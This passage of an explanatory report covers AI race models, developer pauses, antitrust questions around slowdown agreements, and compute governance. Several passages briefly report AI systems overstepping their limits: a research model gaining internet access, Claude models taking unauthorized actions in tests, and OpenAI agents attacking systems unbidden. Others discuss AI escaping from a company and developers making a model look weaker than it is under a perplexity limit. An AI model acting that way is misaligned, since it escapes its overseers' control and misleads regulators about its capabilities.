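When the risk changes with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing risk.

If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, profits grow by about 10 per cent a year when both firms race and 5 per cent when both pace, so pacing pays if the effective hazard is at least 0.05 a year. Just below that level, firms that care only about their own profits would race, even though the risk of disaster over ten years would be about 39 per cent. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at a lower hazard.

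The same condition makes pacing a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each firm keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever speeds up. Breaking away would then start a race, which is worth no more to a firm than steady pacing.

Even so, the firms may not pace. If both slow down, each loses (1 − g)α in growth from its own slower progress but regains (1 − g)β because its rival slows too. A firm whose rival will race regardless regains nothing, so it gains by slowing down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The table gives the value of each in years of current profit, for firms that discount future profit at 20 per cent a year.

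| Hazard of racing (a year) | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.7 | 8.3 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, and the risk of disaster over ten years will be 63 per cent. The earlier example in which buyers distrusted a rushed product had the same structure.

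Restraint also depends on how far the firms have already gone. At a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety research catch up. If the research needed longer, they would race, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the danger in the meantime. Two firms that would have paced themselves from the start may therefore race because they did not begin pacing early enough.

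A firm that is behind races until it catches up, even in the pacing equilibrium. The leader may have to slow down or pause while this happens, and give up its lead. A real company might find that much harder to accept than an agreement between equals.

Developers have more reason to hold back when safety research is faster, because racing then adds less growth. With g at 0.8, the first cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the second from 0.15 to 0.06.

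But cooperation between the firms is not necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm's own progress raises its profit quickly enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm holds back during the other's turn, but the public still faces the risk.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent the secrecy around private models as a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival sees nothing unusual and keeps pacing. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead it never loses. With a one-year lag and g at 0.5, that lead equals half a year of progress at full speed.

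In the example, pacing could survive a lag of up to four years at a hazard of 0.10, but only eight months at 0.06, where racing is almost as profitable. Above 0.15, cheating is not worthwhile however long the lag. Real developers probably keep their models private for months rather than years. If so, secrecy would matter most when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing.

An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an organisation like METR for this role. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, openness usually made teams less careful, but those teams could use the information only to judge how much risk they needed to take to win. Firms that can change speed can also use the information to catch a rival that is cheating.

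In this model, a system poses no danger until its developer releases it. That may be wrong for AI that does research inside the company or could escape from it. If so, the lag before release would hide danger as well as progress.

### A race that greater danger does not stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

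Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it has no effect on which role a player prefers. A player would rather lead as soon as V exceeds:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this region, players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

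Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is 0. Players deploy once V exceeds 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But deployment breaks even only when V reaches 37.5 if D is 100, or 262.5 if D is 1,000. In this version of the model, greater danger does not make players deploy any earlier, but it widens the range of V in which deploying is a mistake.

Danger can lead players to deploy sooner if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With D at 100, the player deploys once the AGI's value, V, exceeds 6.25, to try to prevent its rival from deploying a system it considers more dangerous. With D at 200, it deploys no matter how little the AGI is worth. The paper cites Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as companies whose leaders have justified moving quickly by saying they need to stay ahead of less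 responsible rivals.

The prospect of a shared catastrophe can deter both sides as long as waiting keeps them safe. The model compares only leading with following, so it assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy and create the same chance of catastrophe. Waiting therefore protects nobody. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the expected catastrophe counts only against striking. With the same numbers, the value needed to justify a strike is 37.5 instead of 12.5, and it rises with D.

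The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are more like the rivals in the nuclear standoff. If one holds back, the other may too, and both keep earning. If one speeds up, the other can respond. In the suicide-region model, nobody can respond to a deployment or reverse it, and the loser gets little or nothing. According to the suicide-region paper, a sufficiently costly catastrophe could make restraint stable before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 RAND study, but not once each player assumes the other will accelerate.

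The market of 2026 looks more like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Several developers earn billions of dollars at the same time, and a company can slow down one month and speed up the next. AI that could rapidly improve itself might turn this into a race with one winner. If so, restraint might last for years and then fail near the end, when it matters most. Openness could make the last stage worse, because a developer that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

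Sharing the AGI's value would reduce that temptation. If the follower received 40 per cent of it in the example with D at 100, players would wait until V reached 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two of them combined. Making the leader liable for an extra 2D after an unsafe deployment would have the same effect. No company could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller liability would still delay deployment.

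### How volunteers respond to a rival

The two models make different assumptions about how a player expects its rival to behave. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which pairs of volunteers raced each other, gives some evidence on how people respond. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

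A player who won or tied after taking unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

When the maximum was 90 per cent, always taking the unsafe step was usually a poor choice. Against a rival who always chose the safe step, a player who did the same would earn 59 units on average, while one who always chose the unsafe step would earn about 12. Volunteers in this group still often chose the unsafe step.

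The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. There was no clear difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and people's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. According to the paper's statistical tables, people in that group took unsafe steps somewhat more often than the others, though one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

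The findings about rivals are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not set out to test them. The odds that a player would take an unsafe step were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just taken one. Players may have been copying their opponents, or some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for such differences between pairs, the link was weaker and just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

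The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, also rests on weak evidence. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe step, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when each player's first move was excluded (p = 0.113). The pattern disappeared after a player's own unsafe step.

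Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to adopt whatever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, always taking unsafe steps did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to open with an unsafe step and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to open with a safe step and then copy. Players who copy each other can keep taking safe steps for a long time, but one unsafe step can start a race that neither wanted.

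The experiment cannot show whether a shared danger restrains rivals, because each player's unsafe steps endangered only that player's own winnings. Every group also faced the same competition, so testing its effect would require some volunteers to play without a rival or for a smaller prize.

### Safety that customers can see

Competition may encourage caution when accidents drive customers away. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The model covers everyday failures, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot about cancelling a booking, but not catastrophes. Each accident loses the travel agency money or damages its reputation. The developer and the agencies can make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data.

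An agency buys data until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar. If doubling the amount of data halves the cost of accidents, the agency will want this much in total:

√(bA/c)

Here b is the cost of accidents with one unit of data, c is the price of a unit, and A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise. The number of competitors affects the result by changing A.

An agency with fewer accidents can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this but the industry as a whole does not, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But each additional competitor also reduces every agency's sales, so each agency saves less money by preventing accidents.

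Suppose the agencies' services are close substitutes, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. With two agencies, each wants 29 per cent more safety data than would be best for their combined profit. With five, the excess is 91 per cent, although each agency wants 20 per cent less data than it would if there were only two. More competition therefore raises each agency's spending relative to the level that would be best for their combined profit, but lowers the amount it spends.

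The developer's safety work benefits every agency, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may do less than would be best for the industry. The agencies can make up the difference, but each then pays separately for training that the developer could have done once for all of them.

Frontier developers are the suppliers in this model, so the case with several suppliers matters most for them. Tsoy only sketches this case. In the sketch, competition lowers suppliers' fees but does not change how much they spend on safety. Customers must find it somewhat difficult to switch suppliers, because otherwise price competition would leave the suppliers with no profit.

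Customers can leave a developer whose chatbot gives bad advice, but they cannot punish one after a catastrophe that harms everyone. They may also be unable to tell beforehand that a product adds to the danger. Competition could therefore prevent many of the accidents that customers notice but do little to reduce the shared danger described in the race models.

### What developers have done

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic reserved a similar right in its October 2024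 policy. It reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to that danger.

Such a clause could deter rivals from dropping their safeguards, much as the threat of a race sustains the pacing equilibrium. But Anthropic's reasoning also resembles the logic behind the suicide region, where restraint protects nobody once someone else is going ahead. One careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year. A developer's chance of being able to use its clause that year is then 10 per cent with one rival and 34 per cent with four.

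Developers have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI described a two-week pause in training that followed a hack involving Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

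Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The unauthorized actions occurred in tests for which Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned safety and security tasks to researchers who normally train new models. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

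Neither company stopped developing AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than each company deciding as it goes, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. Anthropic said it would soon explain how it planned to contribute to joint pacing.

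On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. In a December response, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, which did not bind its rivals. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint has only a fraction of the effect of a common rule.

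These pauses show that developers will sometimes slow down for a few weeks while rivals are close behind. It is much harder to tell whether competition made the pauses shorter or rarer, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done with fewer rivals. Most of the pauses followed security failures, which can hurt a company's business even if it doesn't care about the shared danger. Customers might leave a developer whose models break into other companies' systems, so a monopolist could also have had good reason to pause, though a weaker one if its customers had nowhere else to go.

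OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down within weeks of each other. Each may have found slowing down easier because the other was doing the same, as in a pacing equilibrium. But both were dealing with similar incidents, and both had employees publicly calling for a slower pace. Either could have led them to pause at about the same time even if neither had paid attention to the other.

Companies also choose when to pause, and they may pick times when a pause would barely slow their work, such as when they are waiting for new chips. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's private models to tell whether pausing one kind of training slowed its overall research.

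Comparing similar incidents under different competitive conditions would provide better evidence. If developers paused for longer when their nearest rival was a year behind than when it was a month behind, competition would be a likely reason for the difference. The leading developers were too close together in 2026 to allow that comparison.

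## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone has to hope its rivals will do the same. A written agreement would give it more assurance, but competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law.

### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by raising prices or limiting output. Suppose two developers split a market worth 10 equally, and hurrying costs each 2 in extra research. If both hurry, each keeps 3. If they agree to slow down, each keeps 5, and their customers wait longer for better models. The developers gain from the agreement even though nothing in this example is dangerous. A court therefore cannot tell from the agreement alone whether the companies want to protect the public or their profits.

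Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides for itself to slow down does not violate it, even if its rivals independently do the same.

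Some agreements, including those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal per se. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot argue that their prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have offered alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

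An agreement to slow down research does not fit neatly into either group. It resembles a limit on output, which is usually illegal in itself, but courts have rarely ruled on agreements about innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back anti-pollution equipment, and they settled before a trial. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to make cleaner cars than planned federal rules would require. The companies' environmental aims did not prevent the inquiry, which the department dropped after a few months.

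A safety purpose may also be a weak defence in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that defendants could argue that a restraint promoted competition, but not that competition was harmful. The case for pacing is close to the engineers' argument because it starts from the claim that racing makes developers careless. In the earlier example of developers A and B, an agreement to take care would save the public 12, but a judge would normally consider only its effect on competition in the AI market.

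Competitors have more freedom to do research together. Under a 1984 law, courts must judge joint research by its effects on competition, and partners that notify the government pay only actual damages if found liable, rather than triple. Two developers could set up a joint laboratory to study deception by AI models. But the law generally does not protect a clause that limits the partners' own research, and an agreement to slow down would need such a clause.

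Courts also tend to accept technical standards, provided that companies don't use them against competitors. In a 1982 Supreme Court case, an engineering society had a committee that interpreted its safety code. An established maker of boiler safety devices used its influence on that committee to obtain a letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe, then showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable. A committee of leading AI developers that decided which models were safe would also be tempted to use its decisions against newcomers.

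Legal scholars identified these problems before developers were seriously discussing a slowdown. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI companies, from auditing one another's systems to sharing unusually large profits. They found that some could conflict with competition law, such as the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. They also suggested ways to reduce the legal risk.

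### The September 2026 proposal

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

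Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

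He suggested that the US government could mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would help companies compare dangerous test results, but it would not obviously cover a binding limit on progress.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all responded favourably the same day. Altman later welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

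Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part" of a group like OPEC, through which oil-exporting countries coordinate production. The four companies that seemed willing to cooperate had about 84 per cent of the compute used by the five largest developers at the end of 2025. That share is large enough to worry a competition authority, but Meta could still gain on the four if they slowed down.

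Some critics who also wanted a slowdown did not want the industry to run it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a common limit on the pace of development, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, even if Amodei was sincere.

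### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, and they are asking for a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged conduct and three times their losses.

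The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' statements as the acceptance. It uses no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have good reason not to ask publicly whether a plan was legal.

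The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. They may not need to, because under the engineers' case a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies could itself be deadly.

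Proving an agreement will be difficult. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to present facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Saying that the industry should slow down is also different from promising to train a model more slowly. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most because it confirms that three of the companies were working together, but it would help much less if they were only designing safety tests.

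The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. OpenAI and Google both had new flagship models on the market by November, so subscribers would have to prove that even better ones would otherwise have been available. Measuring the value of a model that nobody released would be mostly guesswork.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation when the potential damages are this large. Suppose a court found that 50 million subscribers had each lost $1 of value a month for a year. Their losses would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Any one of the companies found liable could have to pay the whole amount. The news reports of the case were published in the days after the filing, before the companies had answered the complaint or a judge had ruled on it.

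### The dispute over an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, responded to the idea of an exemption three days after Amodei's essay. The commission enforces competition law together with the Justice Department. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

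Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors out. The request goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Permission to compare safety findings gives companies little power to exclude anyone, but if they may also set the pace of development, they could choose a pace or a set of conditions that suits them.

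Opponents of the administration shared its suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they still proposed a way to structure safety talks.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of competition experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special legal protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered them two positions. One was that no exemption is needed, because courts can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from an agreement simply not to compete. The other was that agreements to slow innovation are legally risky whatever their motive, so companies need an exemption or at least official guidance.

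Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. A third objected to the first expert's view because it might let agencies weigh reduced competition against unrelated benefits, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. This expert added that once safety counted as a justification, other social goals might too. One expert preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

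Guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. In 2020 it approved several such plans for pandemic supplies within days or weeks. But a letter states only the department's intentions and cannot stop customers from suing. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could have brought the same case even if OpenAI and Anthropic had held one. The guidance that some experts favoured would therefore protect companies well from government lawsuits but much less well from private ones, which only Congress can reliably block.

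Congress has created limited protection of this kind before. The Defense Production Act has allowed the government to sponsor agreements between competitors in an emergency and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Officials supervised the arrangement, and the defence covered only actions within the approved plan. A waiver for AI safety could have similar conditions, although an administration that sees the request as an attempt by leading developers to keep out competitors is unlikely to offer one.

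### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration chose voluntary commitments instead. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses his new term for AI, with leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

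1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

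The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

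The Accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it leaves the race in Gan's model unchanged, although its audits could make companies more careful. These omissions also make the Accord fairly safe under competition law, because each company agrees to check its own work and remains free to compete.

The regular meetings are legally riskier, because the president's signature would probably not protect the companies if they used the meetings to agree on release dates. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price. Some officials had known about the purchases and tolerated them, but the companies had no immunity because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

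### Limits on capability and how to measure them

By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for a law to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, and would pace frontier development more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei had asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

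Competing developers may be free to campaign together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, even if it would be illegal for them to agree on that limit privately. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly petition the government, even for measures that would hurt their rivals.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A private agreement like this would restrict the quality of competing products, which makes it legally riskier than sharing safety tests. Its best defence is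 that any company could pass the limit by proving that its model was safe enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the n words that really came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

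exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Suppose a model gives three successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid a company to go below a certain perplexity without proof of safeguards. Perplexity is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on which test questions someone chooses.

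Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much better at writing software this way without becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

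Kaplan's objection is serious because developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but a company close to the limit would want its model to look weaker than it was. It could train the model to be less certain about ordinary prose while improving its work on code. A combination of measures would be harder to manipulate, particularly if outsiders chose some of the tests in secret and ran them on unreleased models, but would also leave more room to dispute whether a company had reached the limit.

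### A private agreement, an exemption or a law

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer.

The three proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It is the closest of the three to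 Gan's common rule because it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

| | Could customers sue? | Who must comply? | What happens to a company that cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Yes | Companies that sign | Probably nothing, since courts do not enforce illegal agreements |
| Private agreement with a business review letter | Yes | Companies that sign | Whatever the agreement provides, if it is lawful |
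| Private agreement with an exemption | Not over conduct the exemption covers | Companies that sign | Whatever the agreement or the exemption provides |
| Law setting a common rule | Not over conduct the law requires | Every developer the law covers | Penalties set by Congress |

Cheating would be easiest under a private agreement. A developer could describe work that makes its models more capable as safety research, or keep a finished model private and use it to build the next one. An antitrust exemption would make the agreement lawful without making cheating less profitable. A law with large penalties could make cheating less profitable, but only if it covered what companies do internally. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would leave a developer free to keep building more capable models in private.

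Rivals cannot see a company's private models, so evaluators inside the company would be the most likely to notice early if it broke an agreement to slow down. Under Amodei's September plan, a company that invited evaluators in could presumably also ask them to leave. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be harder to remove, though they would need enough technical skill to recognise disguised research. An antitrust exemption could also protect only companies that accept inside evaluators, which would make it more useful than one that just lets companies talk to each other.

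A private agreement could exclude smaller companies if its members controlled something those companies needed, such as the compute that Google rents out. If the members agreed to rent only to companies that accepted their safety standard, they could keep a newcomer out of the market. A court would probably treat that more severely than an agreement to use a shared test. A broad antitrust exemption might take away the newcomer's right to sue.

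A law can also favour large companies. Suppose complying with it costs $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 14 per cent of the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed spending on research and training compute. Congress could exempt smaller developers until their models passed a certain level of capability, but a company just below that level would then have a reason to stay there or hide how capable its models were.

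Congress may also act too slowly. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. The danger Amodei described in September 2026 could arrive a year or more before that.

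## Can governments use the chip supply and merger law to shape the field?

A law that limits the pace of AI development will work only if the government can tell who is breaking it and stop them. That is hard to do by monitoring software, because anyone can copy and hide it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is much easier to control. A government could use it to find out who is building powerful models, steer resources towards some developers, and enforce rules on all of them.

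### Why compute is easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute to shape AI development because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers make the chips. Events since 2024 have supported some of these reasons more than others.

Large data centres have become even harder to hide. A big cluster in 2024 had about 20,000 H100s and drew roughly 25 megawatts. The first phase of the SoftBank Energy campus in Ohio, at 4.25 gigawatts, will draw 170 times as much. Epoch AI can already track SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis from outside. But an outsider who finds a data centre doesn't know whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. A government would need inspectors inside or reports from the owner to find out.

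Compute is excludable because a chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Ideas are harder to restrict because people can copy them, which is why the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption. In practice, compute has proved less excludable than this argument suggests. The owner of a chip can exclude anyone, but a government can do so only if it knows where the chip is and who is using it. Smugglers can move chips, and companies can rent them from abroad. Distillation also gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's compute without access to the chips.

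Chips are easy to count and their speed is easy to measure, but it is harder to predict what a given amount of computing will produce. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. Any such threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. A threshold for single training runs also doesn't cover the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute.

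The small number of suppliers makes the rest of a government's task easier, because it can follow most of the world's AI chips by watching only a few companies. Akimitsu's concentration figures strongly support this. They also show a limit, since a government that wants control may have no authority over the supplier.

### Changing the price of compute

Controlling chips does not have to mean banning them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens to safety when someone changes the price of compute. Each developer in their model buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. Its performance p and safety s are:

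p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more compute. The number θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety, s, is the odds of not causing a disaster, so a developer with s = 9 has a 9 in 10 chance of not causing one.

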